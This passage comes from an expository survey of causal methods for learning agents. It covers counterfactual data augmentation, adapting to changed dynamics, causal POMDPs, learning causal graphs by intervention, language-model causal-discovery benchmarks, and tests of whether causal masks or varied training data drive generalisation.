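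Local independence can also be used to create training data. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) proposes swapping parts of recorded transitions that did not interact. Suppose a robot's hand and a ball move along a line, and the agent has recorded two transitions:

| Recording | Hand moves | Ball moves |
|---|---|---|
| First | from 2 to 3 | from 8 to 7 |
| Second | from 6 to 7 | from 1 to 1 |

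The hand and the ball are far apart in both transitions. Combining the hand from the first with the ball from the second gives a new transition in which the hand moves from 2 to 3 and the ball stays at 1. This transition never happened, but it is what would have happened from that starting point. The method needs no world model to produce it, because it copies each object's positions before and after the step together.

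Combining the second hand with the first ball makes both end up at 7. In reality they would have collided, so the method must reject this combination. It must also reject any recording in which the parts interacted. If the hand had knocked the ball, copying the ball's movement into another scene would produce a ball that starts rolling by itself.

The new data are therefore valid only if the method detects interactions reliably. A thousand recordings with two independent parts allow up to a million combinations, so one missed collision could produce many false examples. The method also creates no new examples of contact, so while an agent can learn that the ball's position is irrelevant to a distant hand, the new data cannot teach it what happens when they touch.

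### Adjusting to a change

If the agent's surroundings change in a way that does affect its task, it has to update the model. AdaRL describes each environment k with a short list of numbers θₖ, called change factors, and keeps everything else the same across environments:

s′ᵢ = fᵢ(parents of s′ᵢ, a, θₖ, noise)

For example, suppose the speed of a cart follows the rule "next speed = speed + push − θ × speed", where θ is the friction of the floor. To keep the cart at a speed of 2, the agent has to apply a push of 2θ. It can learn the speed rule by training on several floors. If a push of 0.5 on a new floor then changes the cart's speed from 2 to 2.1, the agent can work out that θ is 0.2 and the right push is 0.4, without training the policy further. With noisy measurements, it would need a few more steps.

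AdaRL uses the graph to select the factors the policy needs. Like the method for block MDPs, it keeps only the direct and indirect causes of the reward, but these include change factors as well as state variables. Huang and colleagues prove that these causes are sufficient for choosing the best policy and that none is redundant, assuming the graph is correct and the data contain no accidental independences. The colour of the cart, for instance, doesn't affect the reward, so the best policy stays the same when the colour changes, although the network that estimates the state from images may still have to adjust.

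Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on CartPole and Atari games with altered images, dynamics or rewards. AdaRL adapted using a few samples from the new environment. But like invariant methods, it needs training environments that differ in the relevant way, so it could not learn how θ affects the cart if all the training floors had the same friction. The model might also have no factor to represent a change such as a wheel falling off.

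*Causal POMDPs* deal with a shift that the agent has to infer while it is acting. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state and instead keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, extend the belief to cover combinations of a state s and a shift σ. Each shift is an intervention on some of the mechanisms. After taking action a and observing o′, the agent updates its belief as follows:

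b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o′ | s′) · Σₛ b(s, σ) · Πⱼ P(s′ⱼ | parents of s′ⱼ, a; σ)

Suppose a delivery rover knows its position but not whether the ground is dry or icy, and gives each condition a probability of 0.5. A command to move forward works 90% of the time on dry ground and 50% of the time on ice. If the first attempt fails, the probability of ice rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, and after a second failure it rises to 0.96.

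The rover can use this belief to choose a route. Suppose a fast route is worth 10 on dry ground and nothing on ice, while a slow one is worth 6 on either. If p is the probability of ice, the fast route has an expected value of 10(1 − p), so the rover should switch to the slow one when p exceeds 0.4. Plotted against p, the value of the best choice is the higher of two straight lines. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function keeps this piecewise linear and convex form for any finite number of steps and any set of shifts of the type they define. Standard POMDP planners rely on this form, which other kinds of uncertainty about the dynamics can destroy.

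Planning is still computationally hard under the theorem, because the belief now covers every combination of state and shift, and POMDPs are hard to solve even without the extra dimension. The agent also needs the causal model and a list of possible shifts in advance, and the shift must stay the same while the agent is acting. The work is purely theoretical.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that observing a changed distribution may not reveal which shift caused it. Suppose a coin used to land heads 50% of the time and now does so 75% of the time. One possible shift turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns all tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both give 75% heads for a fair coin, but for a coin that used to land heads 80% of the time, the first gives 90% and the second 60%. An agent that infers the shift in one situation could therefore predict wrongly in another.

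The agent may also be unsure of the graph. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) give each possible arrow a probability and use these probabilities to sample a new graph for every prediction. They get the probabilities by training a dense network and measuring how much each input contributes to each output. This shows what the network relies on, which may include spurious correlations, and they call their method "causally-informed" rather than strictly causal.

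Using one fixed graph instead reduced performance by 3.2% on a pole-balancing task and 5.8% on a task where a robot arm pushes an object. Randomly removing inputs during training can itself make a network more robust, so the gain may not depend entirely on having the right probabilities.

The method also did better than PETS, an established dense model, when a ground vehicle had to navigate with noisy position estimates. But noise doesn't explain most of the difference. In one set of trials on the first of two missions, the causal method succeeded every time, both without noise and with moderate noise. PETS succeeded 45% of the time without noise and 93% with moderate noise, so the gap was larger without noise.

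### Starting from pixels

All these methods are simpler when somebody supplies the variables. An agent with a camera has to find them itself, and it can predict well without finding the right ones. Kori and Russo explain that some differences between learned models are harmless, such as storing the red block where another model stores the blue one, but others are not. If a model stores the sum and the difference of two blocks' positions, it can predict perfectly, but changing one of those numbers moves both blocks.

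Prediction and control also need separate tests. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a model can keep enough information to predict what the agent will observe but lose distinctions that affect the agent's reward.

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add an explicit causal graph to existing world models. An ordinary network turns the image into a list of numbers, the plug-in passes these through a learned graph, and the model predicts the next state from the result. Training penalises any cycles in the graph. It also teaches the plug-in to match the simulator's true state, which gives the numbers a fixed meaning, but that true state would not be available for ordinary video.

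The researchers added the plug-in to eight models and tested them on four simulated environments. In each test they changed part of the state, such as an object's position, and checked whether the model's prediction was closer to the correct next image than to the alternatives. These are the average success rates over the eight models:

| Environment | Without plug-in | With plug-in | Models that improved |
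|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

The average gain was large only on the gravity task, and the causal graph may not be the main reason for it. In a further test on that task, one model improved from 11.5% to 31.0% with the full method. When Ding and colleagues bypassed the causal plug-in but kept the other training changes, the model still reached 27.7%. The plug-in could also harm ordinary predictions over longer periods. One chemistry model's success rate at ten steps fell from 78% to 25%. The researchers did not test whether any of the models helped an agent choose actions.

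*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) has no explicit graph. It uses an existing network to divide each video frame into a few "slots", ideally one per object. During training, it hides some objects' slots in all but the first frame, and the model has to work out what those objects did from the others. The model also has to predict all the slots in future frames. It would do badly if it only continued each object's past movement, so it has to learn how objects influence one another.

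The researchers tested prediction on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Hiding four of the seven slots raised overall accuracy to 89.4%, from 82.8% for the same model trained without hiding. On counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if one object had been absent, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different network for finding the objects, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four was worse than hiding none. With that network, Causal-JEPA scored 60.2% on counterfactual questions, compared with 56.1% for the best rival design.

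The counterfactual scores are only indirect evidence of causal prediction, because Causal-JEPA did not have to simulate the scene with an object removed. It extended each video by 32 frames, and a separate network learned to answer the questions from the result. Hiding an object from the model is also different from intervening on it, since the object still affects everything else in the video. Nam and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their model identifies true causes.

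The control task was Push-T, in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The baselines included DINO-WM, which represents an image as 196 patches instead of a few objects. All the models planned by searching for actions whose predicted result was close to the goal.

| Model | Numbers per frame | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, image patches | 75,264 | 91.3% |
| DINO-WM with object slots | 768 | 60.7% |
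| Causal-JEPA without hiding objects | 768 | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA | 768 | 88.7% |

Hiding objects during training therefore added almost 13 percentage points, and brought the compact model close to the one using image patches. The main practical benefit was faster planning, which took 673 seconds for 50 attempts with Causal-JEPA and 5,763 with DINO-WM. The main experiments did not alter the block or its physics after training, so they do not show that the model helps a robot cope with a changed environment.

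## Can agents discover causes by experimenting?

Most of the graph-learning methods so far rely on causes coming before their effects, so arrows only run from one time step to the next. When two variables change within the same step, timing cannot determine the arrow's direction, and observation alone usually cannot either.

Suppose a robot looks into a room from time to time and notes whether a heater and a fan are on. Over many visits it finds these frequencies:

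| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Heater off | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In one possible model, the heater triggers the fan. The heater is on 40% of the time, and the fan is on 75% of the time when the heater is on and 33% when it is off. In another, the fan triggers the heater. The fan is on 50% of the time, and the heater is on 60% of the time when the fan is on and 20% when it is off. Both models reproduce all four numbers exactly, so more visits would not help to tell them apart.

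The robot can find out by switching the heater on itself. If the heater triggers the fan, the fan will now be on 75% of the time. If the fan triggers the heater, the fan will still be on 50% of the time, because the robot has overridden the heater's usual cause. A hundred trials would normally be enough to tell the difference.

If the fan stays at 50%, a hidden thermostat could still be driving both the fan and the heater. To find out, the robot also has to switch on the fan. The heater will then be on 60% of the time if the fan triggers it, but only 40% if the thermostat controls both.

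Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, give a general condition for identifying causal graphs without hidden causes. A set of interventions determines the graph uniquely if, for every arrow, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow joins. An agent would learn nothing about the arrow between the heater and the fan by switching them on together.

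A single intervention can reveal the direction of several causal links. Suppose A and C are related only through B, and become independent once B is known. The graph could be A → B → C, the reverse, or a fork in which B causes both. Setting B changes only C in the first graph, only A in the second, and both in the fork. Observation alone can distinguish a fourth graph, A → B ← C, from these three, because in that graph A and C are independent until B is known.

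An agent can also learn from changes it did not make. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) proposes learning the causal graph from how quickly a model adapts after a change. Suppose the heater triggers the fan, and somebody resets the heater's timer so that it is on 80% of the time instead of 40%. A model with the correct arrow has to relearn only how often the heater is on. A model with the reversed arrow has to relearn three numbers: how often the fan is on (now 67%), how often the heater is on when the fan is on (90%), and how often the heater is on when the fan is off (60%). The method depends on the change affecting only a few mechanisms.

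Agents often cannot directly set the variable they need to, but they may be able to change it indirectly. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent can set only one of two switches, but the system swaps their values after every step. The agent can therefore turn on the second switch by turning on the first and waiting for the swap. Some states remain unreachable whatever the agent does, and the researchers leave open what this means for discovering causes.

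### Finding the variables

All this assumes that the robot knows there is a heater and a fan, but an agent with a camera has to find its own variables. If it chooses them badly, the question of whether one causes another may have no answer. The model that stored the sum and the difference of two blocks' positions would have this problem if only the red block could press a switch. The agent could raise the sum to 10 by moving either block, but the switch would respond only if it moved the red one, so the effect of setting the sum to 10 would be undefined.

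An experiment can hint that an agent's variables mix up two objects, for example if pushing one block changes both stored numbers. But both numbers would also change if each stood for one block and the first block had knocked into the second. In nearly all the experiments below, the researchers supplied the variables, so the results concern finding the causal arrows between variables, not the variables themselves.

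### Learning how to experiment

A designer could program an agent to experiment by setting each variable in turn. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could instead learn to experiment from reward alone. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network with memory on many related problems. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but it can still learn about a new problem by remembering what it has seen.

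Each problem was a system of five variables, one of them hidden. A variable's value was the sum of its parents' values, each multiplied by 1 or −1, plus a little noise. The agent had four steps to gather information, and in each it could set one visible variable to 5 and look at the others. Then the environment set a random visible variable to −5, and the agent chose a variable and received its value as the reward. Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To do better, the agent has to predict how the intervention will affect the other variables. The test used 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even with their variables reordered.

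For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that could only observe. It also chose a variable at each step, but saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5, like a robot that waits until the heater is on. Across all test problems, the experimenting agent was only marginally better (p = 0.06). It was clearly better when a hidden cause affected the variable in the final question, where theory predicts observation should fail.

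The observing agent also did better than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone, but only when the variable in the final question had causes of its own. Otherwise, the correlation and the causal effect are the same. So the agents had learned something about the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it, without being given a causal graph or a rule for using one.

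Dasgupta and colleagues also found that agents which chose their own interventions earned more reward than agents whose interventions were random. This doesn't necessarily show skilled experimentation, because an agent could beat the random one just by never intervening on the same variable twice. Finding the whole structure generally takes one intervention on each of the four visible variables, and four random choices cover all of them only 9% of the time.

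### Learning from recorded experiments

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents practised experimenting for millions of steps. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that an agent can also learn to experiment without running experiments during training. They trained the agent with behavioural cloning rather than reinforcement learning.

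The argument starts from records of an expert working with many different systems. In each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first part is a fixed routine, so an imitator can copy it without understanding it. Carrying out the routine in a new system gives the imitator the information it needs to work out that system's causal graph. It must still use the results correctly, but it has seen many examples of the expert doing so.

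To test this, the researchers trained an agent on systems of five variables, A to E, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, E depended mainly on D, and the agent had to make E as large as possible. It achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whatever had produced the highest E or following correlations.

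Several conditions made this possible:

- The records contained an expert's interventions and their results. Records of the systems running undisturbed would have taught no routine.
- The agent could intervene during the test. When the researchers let it only watch the new system, or removed the exploration phase altogether, it did much worse.
- The training systems were varied. There were 1,277 different graphs in the main experiment. With 428 the agent generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

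The expert's interventions, unlike the doctors' choices in the clinic's file, did not depend on anything missing from the records, so the data are still experimental when someone else reads them.

The agents could also adapt the routine. In systems of ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the expert tested only those. The agents learned to test the right five even when that combination had never occurred in training.

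A harder task used images. The agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and earned a reward for picking the one that was unique in whichever feature currently counted. It could not see which feature that was, but it had a wand that could change an object's features. It learned to make one object unique in colour, for example, and then pick it up to see if a reward followed. The researchers also trained the agent to predict written explanations of each result, and without these it learned much less well. The agent had to recognise the features in the pixels, but the wand and the explanations showed which ones to consider.

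Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features had mattered, and the test was about the third. The model succeeded only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did noticeably worse when the expert in the examples stopped testing as soon as it found the answer, because the examples then contained fewer failed experiments.

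The researchers expect agents trained actively to develop more robust strategies than those trained passively. Confounding also remains a problem for passive learners. The researchers note that their graphs were small and had no cycles, that few experiments were possible, and that they built each agent with the right number of inputs and outputs for its variables.

### Curiosity about uncertain arrows

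In these studies, a short quiz or an expert's example determined what the agent should find out. In a larger environment, an agent needs another way to choose which experiments to try first. Zhao and colleagues reward their agent for going where its causal graph is uncertain.

The agent learns local causal graphs because an action's effect can depend on the state. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. A *Meta-Causal Graph* is a collection of these graphs with a rule for which one applies in each state. The agent learns to group states into meta states and estimates a probability for every possible arrow in each meta state's graph.

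The curiosity reward is the total entropy of these probabilities in the current state. For an arrow with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An arrow with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.08. If the agent knows how unlocked doors behave but has rarely met a locked one, it therefore earns more by seeking out locked doors. At a locked door, it sets a variable, checks whether this changes its prediction for the others, and then adjusts the arrows. However, the formula doesn't depend on which variable the agent sets, so the agent is rewarded for being in an uncertain state but not for choosing the experiment that would reduce the uncertainty most.

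The researchers tested the agent in two environments. Chemical has ten objects, and changing the colour of one can change the colours of others. The causal graph linking the objects is a simple fork or chain if a particular object is red, and dense otherwise. The agent has to produce a given set of colours while noise corrupts some of the objects. In Magnetic, a simulated robot arm handles a ball, and a box attracts the ball only when both are red.

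The strongest competing method in Chemical was FCDL, which also learns several graphs but has no curiosity reward. The table gives averages over eight runs, each followed by its spread.

| Chemical setting | Prediction accuracy, Meta-Causal Graph | Prediction accuracy, FCDL | Reward, Meta-Causal Graph | Reward, FCDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 noisy objects | 63.2% ± 13.9 | 57.8% ± 9.9 | 14.7 ± 2.8 | 14.0 ± 2.0 |
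| Fork, 6 noisy objects | 50.0% ± 8.6 | 47.7% ± 6.7 | 13.3 ± 2.0 | 12.9 ± 2.4 |
| Chain, 2 noisy objects | 52.0% ± 6.6 | 50.7% ± 10.1 | 13.8 ± 3.8 | 11.2 ± 3.5 |
| Chain, 6 noisy objects | 49.7% ± 5.1 | 48.1% ± 5.9 | 12.5 ± 1.4 | 10.6 ± 2.5 |

The new method scored highest in every row, but most of the differences are small compared with the spread. In Magnetic it earned 3.19, against 2.85 for the best rival. The evidence that experimenting was responsible is mixed. In the fork setting with two noisy objects, removing parts of the method that deal with interventions reduced accuracy to 58.2% or 48.3%, depending on the part. With four noisy objects, one of the reduced versions slightly outperformed the full method in both settings. Whether a better graph earns an agent more reward is a separate question.

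Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real interventions use resources, and that their agent has no limit on how much it can intervene. The agent can also set variables directly, which a robot facing a locked door may not be able to do.

### Language models in a simulated laboratory

Language models have already learned a lot about causes from text, so a fair test of whether they can discover causes has to use systems they cannot have read about, as two benchmarks from 2026 do. In both, researchers prompted existing models without training them on the task, by reinforcement learning or otherwise, so the results show what general-purpose models can do but not what an agent could learn from practice.

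In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model investigates imaginary crystals whose properties affect one another according to a random structural causal model with three to seven variables. It usually starts with two earlier measurements. It can then adjust the properties of one crystal and observe the effects, up to 12 times when there are four variables and 20 times when there are six. It must then predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal and state the causal graph. An adjustment adds to a property without cutting its link to its causes, so it is a weaker intervention than do(A = a). It still affects only that property and those downstream of it.

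The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2-high, and Qwen3.5 with and without extended reasoning. They scored the graph with F1, which is 1 if the model names all the true arrows and no false ones. On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its graph scored 0.47. When it could also intervene, it was right 80% of the time and its graph scored 0.80. Interventions helped it find the arrows, which it did not need for the prediction. Interventions without prior observations worked badly for both the prediction and the graph.

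In one test, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a series of experiments selected to leave few causal graphs possible. Its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct with four variables and from 24% to 44% with six, so its own choice of experiments had been limiting its accuracy. However, its graphs became less accurate. The researchers conclude that good data cannot replace choosing experiments oneself. Since these experiments were informative, the errors in the graphs also suggest that the model made poor use of the results.

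The records of individual runs support this. In failed runs, the model tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted its own measurements and to leave about half of the allowed interventions unused. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy with four variables from 48% to 60%, or six more correct answers out of 50.

### Choosing experiments and using the results

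*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes ACED-Bench, which separates the two skills more clearly. In its main part, ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find a remedy. The system has about 25 controls, and the researchers assigned their effects at random so that knowledge of real greenhouses would not help. Each experiment sets any combination of controls on 400 new units. The model passes if its remedy achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its account of the causes is mostly correct.

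Twelve models were each tested on 54 systems. GPT-6 Astra passed on 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17%, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Results varied a lot between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, passed on 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems.

The researchers could see how far each attempt got because a simulator can evaluate every experiment as if it were the final answer. These are percentages of attempts in each model's first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the real cause.

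| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working remedy | Recommended a working remedy | Also explained the causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
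| All twelve models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

In most failures, the model had never tried a remedy that worked. Once a model had run a working remedy, it recommended it 95% of the time. The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control, but often missed the right dose or a second control that had to change with it. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. However, the table does not completely separate choosing experiments from interpreting them, because a model has to interpret one result to choose the next experiment. Only 55% of the working remedies came with a correct explanation.

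The second part, ACED-Query, tells the model which causal question to answer. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the simpler questions right with some version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of the harder ones right, although it hardly ever repaired a system in ACED-Repair. It could answer a causal question when given one, but was bad at working out which one to ask. In one analysis of ACED-Query, models had already obtained strong evidence for the right answer in a third of the failed attempts, so they sometimes had trouble using results too.

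Some failures were due to memory. In the standard test, a model sees only its latest result and its own notes. Showing it the full history raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%, but made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol.

A simple program that tested the controls in order of their correlation with the output did almost as well as the best model at finding remedies. It found a working remedy in 51% of systems, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for random trials. Chen and colleagues designed the systems so that trusting correlations would usually fail, but correlations were still a useful guide to what to test. The program was poor at explaining the causes, and it did not solve the systems with two causes either.

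### A proposed reason for the failures

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that such failures are built into the way language models learn. They consider models that read a list of which variables correlate and then judge a causal claim. Two different graphs can have almost identical descriptions, especially if there are many variables. For a certain class of predictors, the difference between the scores of two candidate answers is at most

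Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the predictor's weights, κ limits the size of its internal features, and δ measures how far the two cases are from looking identical to it. If Bκ is 1, the limit is 0.2 for δ = 0.02 and only 0.02 for δ = 0.0002. As graphs grow, δ shrinks, and the predictor can no longer tell the answers apart.

The theorem covers only predictors that behave like kernel methods, judging a new case by its similarity to known ones, and whose weights stay within a fixed limit. Fine-tuning resembles this if it barely changes a model's internal features. A model that develops new features, or works through the problem in steps, may not meet these conditions, so the theorem does not prove that language models in general must fail. The paper also illustrates its argument with a chain and a fork, which it wrongly treats as distinguishable by observation. No predictor could use correlations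 to tell them apart.

The proposed remedy moves the decision out of the language model, without training the model for the task. The model suggests several candidate graphs, and a separate program looks for the question that would best distinguish them, such as whether the fan would change if somebody switched on the heater. The language model answers, and the program updates the probability of each graph, assuming that 10% of answers are wrong. With two equally likely candidates, one answer moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and a second answer that agrees moves them to 0.99 and 0.01.

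On Corr2Cause, an existing test with up to six variables, this raised the F1 score of the model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100. A smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on more than 200,000 examples scored 92.0. Roy and Parbhoo also built a test with up to 24 variables. The correct answer in that test was always no, so a program that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. GLM-5.1 exceeded 80% accuracy on it, and a much smaller fine-tuned model averaged 52%.

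Breaking a causal problem into small questions therefore seems to help a language model reason about the evidence it has. But the "interventions" in this study were questions to the model, not changes to a real or simulated system. Such questions can bring out what the listed correlations imply, which is all that Corr2Cause requires, but they add no new evidence. If the robot asked a language model what the fan would do, the model would have only the table of frequencies to go on, which fits both causal directions.

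## Is it the causal graph that helps, or the varied data?

Causal agents often have two advantages over their rivals in an experiment. They have a causal graph, and they have learned from data that contain interventions, such as random actions or deliberately altered environments. If they win, the graph may deserve little of the credit. Suppose four agents get these scores in a changed environment (the numbers are invented):

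| Training data | Without a graph | With the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's behaviour only | 40 | 45 |
| Varied behaviour | 78 | 80 |

Varied data alone would have produced a gain of 38 points, and the graph alone only 5. If researchers compared only the first agent with the last, they would report a gain of 40 points without showing these separate effects.

A fair test trains agents on the same data with and without the true causal graph. It should also train agents with a graph discovered from the data, because the true graph is usually unknown in practice, and with a random graph that has as many arrows as the true one. A graph normally acts as a *mask* that hides supposedly irrelevant inputs from the network. Hiding inputs can make a network more robust whichever inputs are hidden, so if a random graph works as well as the true one, the benefit does not come from knowing the causes.

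The test should also include changes the method was not built for. The tests of causal dynamics learning, for example, moved objects that a correct graph leaves out, the kind of change that most favours a graph.

### Random actions in demonstrations

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained 1,240 world models while varying both the graph and the data. They studied teams of agents whose shared plans do not appear in the recordings. A model trained on such recordings can mistake coordination for physical causation. For example, if two cars always move off together at a green light, the model may learn that one car's movement causes the other's.

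To break such habits, the researchers mixed random actions into the expert demonstrations:

P^σ(a | s) = (1 − σ) · π_exp(a | s) + σ · ζ(a)

Here π_exp is the expert's policy, ζ is a random choice that ignores the plan, and σ is the strength of the intervention, from 0 for pure expert play to 1 for random play. With five possible actions, a uniform ζ and σ = 0.25, the expert's preferred action has a probability of 0.8 and each of the others has 0.05. Each agent randomises independently of the others.

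The researchers used three tasks. In Two-Door, the agents have to open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, they have to reach their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and one has to step into a recess to let the other pass. The researchers ran each task with full and with limited observations, and ran Navigation with two, three and four agents.

An algorithm for time series then searched the recordings for causal links. The mask weighted each link from 0 to 1 according to the strength of the statistical evidence for it. The main comparison was with a network that learned from the same recordings without a mask.

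As σ rose, the discovered graphs came closer to the true ones. The world models also better predicted what would happen under an "adversarial" policy very different from the demonstrations, with errors up to a hundred times smaller in Navigation. Across all the models, more accurate graphs were associated with better predictions, but this relationship disappeared when σ was fixed. When the agents could see the full state, the model without a graph did as well as the one with a mask.

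σ is a confounder here, as severity was in the clinic. More random actions make the graph easier to discover and, separately, give the network more to learn from. Adding demonstrations at the same σ did little for either.

The mask did help when the agents saw only part of the state and when the layout changed, such as when the researchers stretched the Two-Door room. Corrupting the mask made predictions worse than using no mask, more so at higher σ.

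The design of the mask may explain part of this result. The mask weights each input by its strongest link to any part of the next state. It can therefore remove a variable that affects nothing, but if a door's position affects only the door, the model can still use that position to predict where an agent will go. A network can also undo a partial weight, for instance by doubling an input that the mask has halved. So the experiment is better evidence against this kind of mask than against causal graphs in general.

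### A graph for tic-tac-toe

The tic-tac-toe experiments in the same paper come closer to a fair test. Some of the models use a separate network to predict each square, with a mask that limits which inputs that network receives. Ghosh and colleagues compared the true graph, discovered graphs, random graphs with the same number of arrows, and no graph.

Once the training games contained random moves, the discovered graphs worked as well as the true one. The random graphs were worse in every run, and with a million games their errors were 10,000 to 100,000 times larger. This factor is less impressive than it looks, because a square's next state depends on its current state and on the move, and a random mask often hides one of these. More data cannot help a network that lacks the information it needs, while the errors of the other networks keep shrinking, so the ratio grows. The comparison shows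 that a wrong graph does harm, but testing whether the right graph helps requires a comparison with no graph.

The researchers made that comparison with games that broke the rules, where one player moved twice in a row or O went first. All the training games had followed the rules. With the mask, the model predicted the results of illegal moves as well as those of legal ones. Without it, accuracy on illegal moves was low and even fell as the training games became more random.

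In a legal game, the marks on the board determine whose turn it is. Random moves change where a player puts a mark but never whose turn it is, so the unmasked model learned to associate the player with the marks on the board. The mask prevented this by hiding the rest of the board from each square's network. The graph thus made up for a kind of variation the data lacked.

The difference also affected agents that used the model to choose their moves. When O went first, looking further ahead helped the agent with the mask but not the one without it. In another version of the game, where marks fell to the bottom of the board, every model failed, including one with the true graph of the original game, because the mechanism had changed.

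Ghosh and colleagues also tested variety of situations and variety of actions separately. One dataset had the same boards as the randomised games but always showed the expert's move. Models trained on it did worse than models trained on the randomised games in every comparison. A second dataset varied the moves, but only on the few boards that occur in the expert's game. With the mask, models trained on this second dataset could predict most unfamiliar moves, even though the data covered almost none of the possible boards.

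### Masking a robot's camera image

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used masks to make a simulated robot ignore distractions. The robot learns from demonstrations to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lie in the same places. When the researchers removed these cubes, the success rate of an ordinary imitation learner, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), fell from 89% to 23%.

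The Causal-ACT method follows de Haan and colleagues' approach to causal confusion. An image network turns the camera picture into 153,600 numbers, called features. Training switches these on and off at random. Afterwards the robot attempts the task with 50 different subsets of the features, and a regression on the rewards selects one to keep. The "causal graph" is the list of features that may influence the action.

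The alternative was *domain randomisation*, a standard technique in robotics that varies the simulated scene during training. Here the scene contained one to six extra cubes, with varying colours and positions. The researchers tried four versions, which differed in how often all six cubes were present. The table gives success rates with no extra cubes in the scene, averaged over three training runs with 50 attempts each.

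| Method | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it to the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| ACT, randomised, always six extra cubes | 75% | 59% | 34% |
| ACT, randomised, six cubes in 69% of scenes | 87% | 70% | 48% |
| ACT, randomised, six cubes in 49% of scenes | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| ACT, randomised, six cubes in 17% of scenes | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, selected features | 88% | 84% | 82% |
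| Causal-ACT, random features | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| Causal-ACT, all features | 10% | 8% | 2% |

With random features, the robot touched and lifted the cube about as often as with the selected ones. It completed the pass 48% of the time, twice as often as plain ACT but well short of 82%. Much of the benefit therefore came from training with random masks rather than from finding the right features. This resembles dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them.

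The selection step accounts for the rest, but it also gave Causal-ACT the rewards from 50 attempts at the task, which plain ACT never had. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the extra cubes were on the table during these attempts. If they were not, the robot was practising in the test environment. Fifty attempts are also far too few to determine which of 153,600 features matter. The selected features worked well together, but there is little reason to think that they form the true causal graph.

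The result for all features is not a fair measure of having no graph. During training, the network received about half of the features at a time, so the full set was itself an unfamiliar input. The researchers suspect that this contributed to the failure.

Domain randomisation, which used no causal graph, achieved the highest success rate, but only when the number of cubes varied widely. Varying only the colours and positions of six cubes raised success from 23% to 34%. The robot needed to see scenes with few cubes during training to cope with a scene that had none.

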